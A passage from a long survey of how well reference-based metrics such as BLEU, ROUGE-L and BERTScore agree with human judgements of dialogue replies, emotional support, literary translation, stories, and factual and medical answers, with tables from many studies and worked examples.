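|---|---|---|
| BLEU up to bigrams | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU up to 4-grams | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so none of the Ubuntu correlations differs reliably from zero. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain these weak correlations, because when the researchers split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. The test should also have been fairly easy, since a random reply is usually much worse than one a person wrote for the conversation.

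Even BLEU's 0.36 correlation came partly from matches unrelated to content, since it fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. With the 4-gram version of BLEU, only four replies scored above one billionth. Its correlation came from the smoothing, which let a few matching words and bigrams add a tiny amount to the score.

The sensible reply about the Turing film gets a BLEU score of 0, but metrics can also give a bad reply a high score. In one Twitter exchange, a person who has "never felt more sad" asks whether a friend really wants to hear the long story. The friend's actual reply is that they have all day, and "youre welcome". A model's reply, "i know, i'm just so happy for you", scored high on the embedding metrics and low with the raters. Liu and colleagues suspect that "happy" and "welcome" have similar embeddings, and that the shared word "i" also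 raised the score.

They also found that embedding metrics clearly separated some models on the Ubuntu data, even though the same metrics had no correlation with the human ratings there. They conclude that researchers should test a metric on a new task before using it. This is good advice, but the correlations over single replies don't prove that the metrics ranked the models wrongly, and the study, with only 20 conversations per set, was too small to settle that.

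BERTScore did not exist in 2016, but Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside the older metrics in *CausalScore*. They used three collections of conversations: DREAM, from English exams; ESConv, between people in distress and their supporters; and MSC, long chats between strangers. They took 100 unfinished conversations from each collection and gathered four replies to each conversation, one from a person and three from models. Three students compared each pair of replies, and each student's choice counted as a vote. These are the rank correlations between the votes and the metrics' scores.

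| | DREAM, relevance | DREAM, overall | ESConv, relevance | ESConv, overall | MSC, relevance | MSC, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

None of these is statistically significant. METEOR and BLEURT did no better. The researchers' own reference-free metric reached 0.31 to 0.42, but they trained it on annotated conversations from the same three collections.

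In one of their examples, a man asks about the rent for a flat, and the reference gives the price as 200 dollars a month. The reply "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money" got 8 of 9 possible votes for relevance, and "It looks nice. Would you like to see it?" got 2. Their BERTScores were 0.855 and 0.846. A third reply, which repeated the address and put the rent at 6,487,258 dollars, got 7 votes but had the lowest BERTScore of the three, 0.843.

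These correlations are oddly low, however. The human reply in this example is the reference, so its BERTScore is 1.0. If the calculation included such perfect scores and students usually preferred the human replies, the correlations should be well above zero. Either the students had no such preference or the calculation left out the human replies. When GPT-4 was prompted to rate the replies, its correlations were also only −0.02 to 0.16, so this seems to have been a hard test for almost any method. I would not assume that BERTScore would show zero correlation in other tests.

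More references help somewhat, as Gupta and colleagues found with five per conversation, but even then their correlations stayed below 0.3.

### Emotional support

Most research on comforting replies uses one of two datasets, EmpatheticDialogues or ESConv. EmpatheticDialogues has short English conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. ESConv has 1,053 longer conversations, with about 30 turns each, on problems such as losing a job or a family member. In both, researchers use the listener's actual next turn as the reference.

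*Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, lists twelve papers that used ROUGE-L and two that used BERTScore. Papers usually report such scores with human ratings. *FiSMiness* (2025) reports BLEU and ROUGE-L along with ratings by interns. *ES4R* (2026) uses BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as its primary automatic metrics for empathetic replies, while people rate qualities such as depth of empathy and whether the advice is practical.

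Privacy can be a practical reason for this. *CARE* (2026) compares models' replies with what counsellors wrote at about 6,000 points in Hebrew and Arabic crisis conversations. Privacy rules kept the conversations on the organisation's own computers, which ruled out models such as GPT-4o and Claude, but BLEU and BERTScore can run on almost any machine.

Most papers print metric scores and human ratings side by side but don't calculate the correlation between them. Sometimes the published figures allow a rough check. *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) compares its system with seven others on EmpatheticDialogues, all built on the same small model, Mistral-7B. Twenty people made 800 blind comparisons between a reply from EmoStance and a reply from one of the others. The table shows how often they preferred the other system, excluding ties, next to the metric scores on the whole test set.

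| System | Chosen over EmoStance | BERTScore | BLEU up to bigrams | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibyl | 57% | 0.649 | 0.024 | 0.112 | 0.203 |
| Mistral, unchanged | 46% | 0.635 | 0.017 | 0.091 | 0.204 |
| Mistral, told how to respond to emotions | 44% | 0.635 | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0.220 |
| EmPO-DPO | 42% | 0.648 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.169 |
| Mistral, trained on example replies | 37% | 0.644 | 0.033 | 0.131 | 0.162 |
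| APTNESS | 27% | 0.619 | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.191 |
| CASE | 22% | 0.624 | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| EmoStance | | 0.652 | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.159 |

Across the seven competitors, the rank correlation between people's choices and the scores works out to 0.75 for METEOR, 0.64 for BERTScore, −0.11 for BLEU and −0.32 for ROUGE-L. With so few systems, a correlation would need to be about 0.79 to be significant, and several of the human percentages are too close to tell apart. METEOR's lead is also misleading because METEOR ranks EmoStance second to last of the eight systems, although people chose EmoStance more often than not against every system except Sibyl.

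People liked CASE least, but its BLEU score is nearly twice that of unchanged Mistral, and its ROUGE-L score is the best of the seven systems. A simple program flagged 47% of CASE's replies as generic or very short, against 2% for unchanged Mistral, and CASE's replies also resembled each other far more than any other system's did. Stock phrases are common in the references too, so replies that use them match easily. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE-L, BERTScore put CASE below unchanged Mistral, as people did.

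Training on example replies from EmpatheticDialogues had a similar effect. It roughly doubled Mistral's BLEU score, but there was no sign that people liked the replies better. A model trained this way learns how people in the dataset tend to write, which raises its BLEU score because BLEU measures word overlap with their replies.

*ESC-Skills* (2026) reports that human ratings on ESConv largely agreed with its automatic metrics. But raters favoured the paper's own method for all three models it discusses, so any metric that always favoured that method would have agreed too.

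Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ER-EDF*, tried to make BERTScore more sensitive to empathy. One version matches only words related to empathy or distress, and the other takes its embeddings from a model trained to recognise emotions. Each agreed with people's choices between two replies about 75% of the time. However, people chose replies from the team's new system over those from the ordinary one in about 80% of comparisons, so if the pairs were the same, always picking the new system would have beaten both metrics. Kendall's tau, which also takes into account the size of the score difference, was a more modest 0.22 for the first version and 0.13 for the second.

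### One listener's reply as a standard for comfort

The reply in the data is what one person happened to say, and another listener might have responded quite differently. Jin, Ge and Tian make this point about their own tests and treat the reference as one plausible reply rather than the correct one.

Sometimes the actual reply in a conversation isn't comforting. For ER-EDF, the researchers needed replies to emotional remarks in two collections of acted speech, one of them from the sitcom *Friends*. The original next lines were often unsympathetic or even confrontational, so the researchers had a language model write new ones. Nine people ranked the original and two model-written replies in 77 conversations by how empathetic they were, and placed the model-written replies above the original in 84% to 88% of cases. The model had been told to be empathetic, while a sitcom line may be meant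 as a joke rather than as comfort. Still, using the original lines as references would have penalised the replies that people found more empathetic.

Counsellors' replies are a much better source of references, but they depend on the earlier conversation and what the counsellor knows about the person. A counsellor who has already asked three questions may now offer advice, and one who knows that the person lives alone may ask about tonight. If the reference gives advice, a model that asks a sensible fourth question gets almost no credit. We also can't tell from the reference whether the counsellor's reply helped.

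In ESConv, the people who sought help rated their supporters' empathy afterwards. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that most of these ratings are 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation for any metric to explain. In 65 conversations, the scores a language model gave using a list of criteria had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the seekers' empathy ratings and 0.40 with the supporters' ratings of their own replies' relevance.

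So human ratings of comfort don't all measure the same thing. The raters in the EmoStance and ER-EDF tests were onlookers who had not lost anything. A metric could agree perfectly with their ratings and still poorly predict whether the grieving dog owner would feel better.

### Originality in literary translation

Readers value originality in creative writing, but reference-based metrics penalise it, as with the lighthouse poem. Using an original text as the reference does not solve this, because two original texts usually differ from each other as much as either differs from an ordinary one.

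Literary translation is a useful test because the source text fixes the content but leaves the translator some freedom. In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) looked at passages that have no routine translation, such as metaphors and idioms. Translators can reproduce such a passage or make what the paper calls a creative shift by departing from it. In one English sentence, a character "had emerged from her book". The machine translation into Catalan says that she "had come out", while the human translator wrote that she had lifted her head.

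If a second translator had written "looked up from the page", it would match the human reference translation about as badly as the machine's literal version does, even though it is the same kind of solution as the reference.

Gerrits and colleagues used six texts of 97 to 182 words, two poems, two pieces of short stories and two pieces of thrillers, half in English and half in Russian. Professional literary translators put the English texts into Dutch and Catalan and the Russian ones into Dutch. GPT-4o translated them as well, and the professionals also corrected GPT-4o's versions. The professionals then marked errors, and gave "kudos" for especially good solutions, while three doctoral students who also translate classified the creative shifts. A single index combines all this:

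$$\text{CI} = 100 \left( \frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{difficult passages}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{kudos}}{\text{words in the source}} \right).$$

The researchers tried nine metrics, using the human translations as references for the seven that need them. Agreement was best for errors, where BLEURT's rank correlation was 0.39. For creative shifts, the highest correlation was 0.2, for BLEU and chrF. Four of the nine metrics had negative correlations, meaning that translations with more creative shifts tended to get lower scores.

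The sample is very small. Three language pairs with three texts each make nine human translations, and once these serve as references, a reference-based metric has only 18 other translations to score. A rank correlation over 18 points must reach about 0.47 to be significant, so even the 0.39 could be chance. The study is better evidence that the metrics don't correlate strongly with creativity than that they give creative translations lower scores.

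The averages for the corrected and uncorrected machine translations are less gloomy, at least for BLEU.

| | CI, corrected | CI, machine | BLEU, corrected | BLEU, machine | BERTScore, corrected | BERTScore, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 28.9 | −15.9 | 37.8 | 31.4 | 87.2 | 84.2 |
| English to Catalan | 15.2 | −31.6 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Russian to Dutch | 32.2 | −50.8 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 68.3 | 68.1 |

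BLEU scores the corrected version higher in all three comparisons, as the professionals did. BERTScore gets one comparison wrong and gives nearly equal scores in another, where the professionals saw an enormous difference. Three comparisons are too few to recommend BLEU for poetry, but they fit the general rule that average scores agree with human ratings better than scores for single texts do.

The correlations for creative shifts and for the index were much higher for thrillers than for poems. Thrillers also had fewer creative shifts, so the metrics seem to have worked best where there was least creativity to measure. This is only suggestive, because each genre had just six scored translations.

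The researchers also had GPT-5.2 mark errors and classify the difficult passages without a reference, but the index calculated from its answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with the professionals' index, which is not significant. It marked 15 of the 38 solutions with kudos as errors. It also flagged a translator's change from the American "second floor" to the Dutch "first floor", although both refer to the same floor. It found more errors than the professionals did in the human translations and fewer in the machine translations.

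### Stories

A short prompt leaves even the content of a story open. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) built the largest test, HANNA, to compare 72 metrics with human ratings. It has 1,056 stories by systems that predate ChatGPT. Three crowd workers rated each story for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The reference was a human story for the same prompt.

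The 2024 follow-up reports correlations with human ratings for both individual stories and systems. For individual stories, the usual metrics had a Kendall's tau of at most 0.18, averaged over the six criteria. A tau of 0.18 means that a metric and the raters put about 59% of pairs of stories in the same order. For systems, tau ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, with BERTScore among the highest. A tau of 0.57 means that they agreed on the order of nearly four in five pairs of systems. A single human rater, compared with the average of all three, reached 0.73.

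This is the same gap as in the invented example at the start. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their reliability was 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, so no metric could have predicted their ratings of individual stories very well.

The system-level figure is the one most likely to mislead today, because the old systems differed enormously in quality. When Chhun and colleagues had a language model rate stories from 1 to 5, HINT, one of the old systems, averaged 1.5 and GPT-2 averaged 2.6, while five newer models all averaged between 3.8 and 4.1. A metric can rank GPT-2 above HINT just by separating readable stories from broken ones. I doubt that BERTScore, computed against one human story, could put the five newer models in order.

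*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that the character-based metric chrF was also among the better ones on HANNA, though it still advises using human raters. I find it a little surprising that counting runs of letters can compete with neural networks. Perhaps none of the metrics measured much beyond whether the text was normal English on roughly the right subject.

Newer studies don't change the picture much. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) deals with retelling an existing story, which leaves less freedom than inventing one. Of BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, only BERTScore correlated positively with all three human criteria, and its average correlation was 0.17. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compares 32 set-ups for continuing a story and finds a rank correlation of 0.70 between BERTScore and an LLM judge. But this doesn't measure agreement with human ratings, and some of the correlation was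 built in because one of the judge's criteria was consistency with the reference. Almost all of these results concern short texts, and *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) notes that attempts to build better story metrics have also been limited to short stories.

### A human story as a yardstick

A reference story may be more useful when it isn't used to compute a similarity score. Chhun and colleagues asked four language models to rate the HANNA stories and explain their ratings, once without a reference and once with the human story for the same prompt. They told the models to use the human story only for comparison and not to rate it.

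| Judge | System-level tau without the human story | With the human story |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Llama-13B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Three of the four judges ranked the systems better when given the human-written story, though only ChatGPT improved by much. Beluga, the best judge, got slightly worse. Agreement with human ratings of individual stories tended to fall.

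The gain is small and these are old models, but the idea avoids the conflict with originality because a judge can find a story better than the human one even if the two aren't similar. The conflict returns in the FlexMUSE tests, where the judge was told to give higher scores to texts closer to the reference.

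## Informative answers: agreement with human ratings

Two good answers to an informative prompt can include different true points, in a different order and in more or less detail, and a reference-based metric counts these differences as errors. This happens even though the facts limit what a correct answer can contain, which makes informative prompts look like the safest open-ended prompts for these metrics.

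Suppose the reference is "Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn, so the yellow pigments in the leaf show through." The candidate "Melanin breaks down in autumn, so the yellow pigments in the leaf show through" is false because melanin is a pigment found in human skin. A second candidate, "Shorter days and cool nights prompt the tree to stop making its green pigment," is true.

| | False answer | True answer |
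|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.92 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The true answer shares only the word "the" with the reference. BERTScore could match "green pigment" with "chlorophyll", but the reference contains nothing similar to day length or temperature, and a wrong name or number lowers BERTScore very little. So the false answer would probably score higher on BERTScore too.

### Long explanations

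The leaf question is typical of long-form question answering, where a system writes a paragraph in reply to a "why" or "how" question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system for ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system topped the public leaderboard with a ROUGE-L of about 23 out of 100, but they then showed that this result meant little.

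Repeating the question, or using the answer to a random other question, could score higher on ROUGE-L than RAG, a well-known system that looks up documents before it answers, which scored 14. For one question about shielding electronics, the human answer scored 18.6 and an unrelated answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4. Long English texts share many common words whatever their topic, and all of these can raise the ROUGE-L score.

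ROUGE-L also ranked the new system above the people who wrote the references. Volunteers who compared the two disagreed with this ranking. In one set of comparisons, they chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

By 2023 the human answers were no longer reliably better. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid experts in seven fields to compare answers to recent Reddit questions. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer to a popular human one about 62% of the time. Researchers would normally use the popular human answer as the reference, so on these questions a model could often lose points for giving a better answer. The preference varied widely by field. Experts preferred GPT-3 in 90% of comparisons in economics and law, but in only 24% in history, where the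 human answers were longest.

None of the 12 metrics that Xu and colleagues tried reliably predicted which answer the experts preferred. Their example about baldness suggests why. The human answer gives one theory, about tension in the scalp and a hormone. GPT-3's answer gives hormonal and environmental causes, and the expert preferred it because it was more complete, though the expert noted that both answers left out genetics. If the human answer were the reference, the environmental causes would lower GPT-3's precision.

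The experts didn't always agree with each other either. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history. They weighted accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding differently, so a single score can't match every expert's ratings.

*LFQA-E* (2024) argues that the comparison between metrics may be unfair because these experts had no references. It tested 17 metrics with references that experts had checked, and still concluded that automatic metrics fail at this task. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers and found that style, length and the type of question bias automatic scores.

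Better models haven't removed the difficulty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), overall scores computed by a model agreed with the preferences of "near-experts" 65% of the time, but with those of deep experts only 57% of the time.

### Medical questions

MORQA, released in 2025 and presented at LREC 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind for medicine. Yim and colleagues gathered 16,041 expert judgements of answers to patients' questions, using three collections in each language.

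| Collection | Language | Test questions | References per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermaVQA (skin, with photos) | English, Chinese | 100 | about 9 |
| WoundcareVQA (wounds, with photos) | English, Chinese | 93 | 3 |
| LiveQA (general health) | English | 40 | 1 or 2 |
| MedDialog (online consultations) | Chinese | 259 | 1 |

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat generated the answers, except for LiveQA, where the researchers reused answers and ratings from a 2017 competition. For the English versions of the photo collections, two dermatologists rated the skin answers and two other doctors rated the wound answers. The doctors scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on overall quality and on five narrower qualities, such as factual accuracy and completeness. They could see the references but were free to disagree with them. The table shows rank correlations between the metrics and the ratings.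 The BLEU scores use a variant called deltaBLEU, and the BERTScore and BLEURT scores use the best match among the references.

| Metric | Skin, English | Wounds, English | LiveQA, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
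| BLEURT | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

BERTScore does much better here than in most of the tests on conversation, which fits the idea that facts make good answers more alike. But no correlation reaches 0.5, and no metric does well on every test. BLEURT is among the best for skin questions in English and nearly useless on LiveQA. The ROUGE version also matters a lot. For skin questions in Chinese, ROUGE-2 reached 0.41 and ROUGE-L only 0.12.

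Yim and colleagues conclude that LLM judges significantly outperform the traditional metrics. The correlations clearly support this for wounds, but elsewhere BERTScore often does as well as GPT-4o or better. The judges look far better on another measure, how often a metric's scores produce the same winner or tie as the experts' ratings. On LiveQA, GPT-4o matched the experts 65% of the time and BERTScore 29%. However, the researchers counted any BERTScore difference below 0.05 as a tie. BERTScore values usually lie close together, so this rule probably turned many correct rankings into ties.

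The Chinese results are weaker evidence. A single rater with medical school training but no residency scored how consistent each answer was with the references. A metric that measures similarity to the references should agree with such ratings more easily than with ratings of quality.

Yim and colleagues also calculated a human benchmark for the wound questions by scoring one doctor's answer against the other two doctors' answers.

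| | Doctors, English | GPT-4o, English | Doctors, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

All four automatic scores rank GPT-4o above the doctors, but the human experts ranked it below them. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because its answers had three references and the doctors' answers had only two. The extra reference could easily explain the tiny differences in BERTScore, but probably not the gap in ROUGE-L in Chinese. The human figures aren't quite comparable either, because the doctors' figure is the share of their colleagues' answers that they found acceptable. Still, someone who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that GPT-4o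 gives better advice about wounds than doctors do.

### Short answers about plants and the sea

When an answer only has to state one fact from a given text, there is less choice about what to say. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in French about botanical descriptions, such as what shape a leaf is. A biodiversity expert then rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

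BERTScore correlated best with the expert's ratings, at 0.42 for relevance, 0.32 for accuracy and 0.30 for completeness. ROUGE-L reached 0.34, 0.29 and 0.26 on the same three, and BLEU was lower, at 0.26 for relevance and 0.22 for accuracy. No metric got above 0.20 for fluency or 0.11 for the correct use of botanical terms.

These correlations are low partly because the metrics had few bad answers to detect. The average rating was 4.74 for accuracy and 4.78 for terminology. One expert rated all the answers, so it is unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

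In one example, the model was asked for the colour of the hairs under the leaflets and replied that semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs cover the underside. The reference was "The hairs are white." The expert gave the answer full marks for accuracy and completeness, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100. In another example, the question was only about the base of the leaf, but the reference also described the tip. The model described only the base and got a BLEU score of 8.

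Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with serious factual errors can score high. This is plausible, but none of their printed examples shows it. The closest is a list of plant organs that leaves out the flower stalk and has a BERTScore of 0.96. That list also includes the flowers and petals, which are in the description but not in the reference.

Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found even less agreement. They asked four models 50 questions in Portuguese about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, and three native speakers rated each of the 200 answers. None of the correlations between the ratings and BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR or BERTScore differed reliably from zero. Most answers were again good, averaging 4.63 out of 5 for correctness.

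Answer length explains part of the result. The prompt asked for one short sentence, but Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, tended to write longer answers. People rated it highest on all four qualities, although it had the lowest ROUGE-L and BERTScore. GPT-4o followed the instruction more closely and scored highest on both metrics, but people rated it lowest for completeness. Whether the metrics or the raters ranked the models more accurately depends on how much the short format mattered.

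### True and false references

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022), tries to detect false answers by giving each question a set of true references $T$ and a set of false ones $W$. The score is the similarity to the closest true reference minus the similarity to the closest false one:

$$\text{score}(\hat{x}) = \max_{t \in T} f(t, \hat{x}) - \max_{w \in W} f(w, \hat{x}).$$

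An answer with a positive score counts as true, and one with a negative score counts as false. The subtraction helps because it cancels out wording that the true and false references share. If $W$ included the sentence about melanin, that false answer would score 0.93 − 1 = −0.07 on ROUGE-L, so the one wrong word would make it count as false.

But whoever writes the false references has to think of the error first. Suppose the only false reference is a popular belief, "Frost turns the leaves red and yellow in autumn", and the true reference is still the sentence about chlorophyll. Four candidates then get these ROUGE-L scores.

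| Candidate | Correct? | Similarity to true | Similarity to false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost turns the leaves yellow. | no | 0.21 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Melanin breaks down in autumn, so the yellow pigments in the leaf show through. | no | 0.93 | 0.26 | +0.67 |
| Shorter days and cool nights prompt the tree to stop making its green pigment. | yes | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Frost does not turn the leaves red and yellow in autumn. | yes | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.56 |

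The method gets only the first answer right. The third has almost nothing in common with either reference and is marked false because the false reference is shorter. The fourth is a denial of the misconception, so it has to repeat most of the misconception's words. Embeddings would help only somewhat, since most are not very sensitive to negation.

More references would correct each of these cases. Writing enough of them is realistic for misconceptions, because people tend to repeat the same few false beliefs. It is much harder for a medical question, where a model can get the drug, dose or diagnosis wrong in too many ways to list.

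### When ROUGE decides what is false

A poor metric can undermine research that relies on it, such as work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make. Many researchers build detectors meant to recognise a hallucination without knowing the right answer. To test a detector, they need to know which answers are false, and they often use ROUGE for this, labelling an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is below 0.3.

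*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples of word-overlap scores mislabeling answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". Only one of the answer's twelve words matches the reference, so F1 is 0.15 and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model said "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer is labeled correct.

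With a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words that contains it has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. This is below the 0.3 threshold when $n$ is 6 or more, so a correct answer written as a full sentence almost always fails. On one set of questions people typed into Google, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 7.8% when scored with ROUGE and 39.0% when scored by an LLM judge that compared each answer with the reference.

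The mistakes also affect the detectors' results. For the same model and questions, the table reports each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | False according to ROUGE | False according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
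| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE, the best detector in the table is answer length, because ROUGE labels long answers false. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. It ranks last under ROUGE and first under the judge, so a team that relied on ROUGE would have chosen the wrong method.

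The paper slightly overstates the effect. It reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but it divides the difference by the lower figure. As a share of the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. The effect also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions, perplexity and semantic entropy did about equally well under both kinds of label.

The LLM judge's labels may also be wrong. Three people checked 200 answers, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. According to the appendix, the researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the 0.142 is weak evidence of how ROUGE performs on ordinary answers. The figures don't quite fit this description, because both methods have a recall of 0.957, which is impossible if they disagreed on every answer. The case against the ROUGE labels doesn't depend on this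 check, though, since anyone can verify the arithmetic for "1813".

### Where a reference helps

The references were adequate for short factual answers in these hallucination tests, since the judge used the same ones as ROUGE and could recognise "1813" inside a sentence. ROUGE also ranked the answers fairly well. Taking the judge's labels as right, it scored a correct answer above a false one 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral, compared with 77% and 73% for BERTScore. The fixed cutoff of 0.3 therefore caused much of the error.

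Asking for answers in the same form as the references also helps. When the researchers put five short example answers in the prompt, ROUGE's figures rose to 92% and 88%. On the Google questions, Llama's accuracy was then 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without the examples. The two results may be this close partly by luck, because errors in both directions can cancel out.

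A reference also helps when it contains a fact that the grader could not easily work out. One of the Portuguese questions asked where engineers had installed a particular kind of oil well. A model answered that the text did not specify the place, although the reference named Mossoró, in north-eastern Brazil. GPT-4o, judging with the source text but no reference, gave this answer full marks. BERTScore gave it 0.59, far below the four models' averages of 0.78 to 0.81, though Junqueira and Moreira also criticise this score as comparatively high.

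Yim and colleagues measured the benefit of reference answers by giving LLM judges different numbers of doctors' answers. Judges given none had only the patient's question and photos. The study measured agreement with the experts' ratings by averaging three kinds of correlation.

| Judge and questions | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
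| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Agreement on skin questions more than doubled when the judge was given one reference. The answers to these questions often depend on a diagnosis, which the judge would otherwise have to make from a photo. Further references helped consistently only with wound questions. The experts saw the same references when they rated the answers, which may explain some of the gain. The gain would probably be smaller for a question like the one about leaves, because a reference that mentions chlorophyll gives the judge little new information.

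## What a score means: chance level, answer length and differences between models

A reader who sees a BERTScore F1 of 0.86 may want to know whether the model's answers respond to their prompts at all, and whether the model is better than one that scored 0.85. A metric can be useful for only one of these questions.

Readers need the chance level to tell whether answers respond to their prompts. The chance level is the score a metric gives when it compares answers with references for unrelated prompts. A score of 0.86 is impressive if the chance level is 0.3, but not if it is 0.84.

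### Scores for shuffled answers

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured chance levels on questions from the forum AskReddit. Their February study had used a model's summaries of the replies as references, but this one, from June, uses the replies themselves. The researchers drew 15,000 discussions at random from the 25,000 busiest of September 2025. Five open models, each with 7 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered each question in under 50 words. All five predate the questions, so they can't have memorised the replies. The researchers dropped every question that any model refused to answer, which left 11,528. Half of these had 14 or more replies, and the average was 56.

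The chance level is the score after shuffling each model's answers so that every question is paired with an answer to a different question. Shuffling doesn't change the answers themselves, so their length and fluency stay the same. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Metric | Range of the five models | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |
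| BERTScore F1 | 85.3–86.6 | 84.25 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

The unscaled BERTScore is the highest number in the table, but it is only one to two points above its chance level. The cosine similarity is about six times its chance level.

The shuffled answers still got 13.8%, although rescaling is supposed to put unrelated texts near zero. The reason is best-match scoring, which the researchers used for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, while for the cosine they averaged over the replies. One of many replies will often resemble an unrelated answer by accident. If a single unrelated reply has a 5% chance of scoring above some level, the best of 14 has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged BERTScore over the replies instead, the chance level was about 0.1%. Because the chance level depends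 on the number of references and how the program combines them, researchers can't use the chance level from another study.

The chance level also depends on how varied the prompts are. AskReddit questions range from the best flavour of Pop-Tart to a new name for the Earth, so an answer shuffled to a different question is usually absurd. If every prompt came from a grieving pet owner, an answer written for one owner would often suit another, and the chance level would be higher.

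A response can score above chance just by being on topic. The cruel condolence and the false answer about melanin in the earlier examples would both do so easily. Krishnappa and colleagues call above-chance scoring "validity", but they acknowledge that it shows only that the metric responds to the topic, not that it tracks quality.

### Effect sizes

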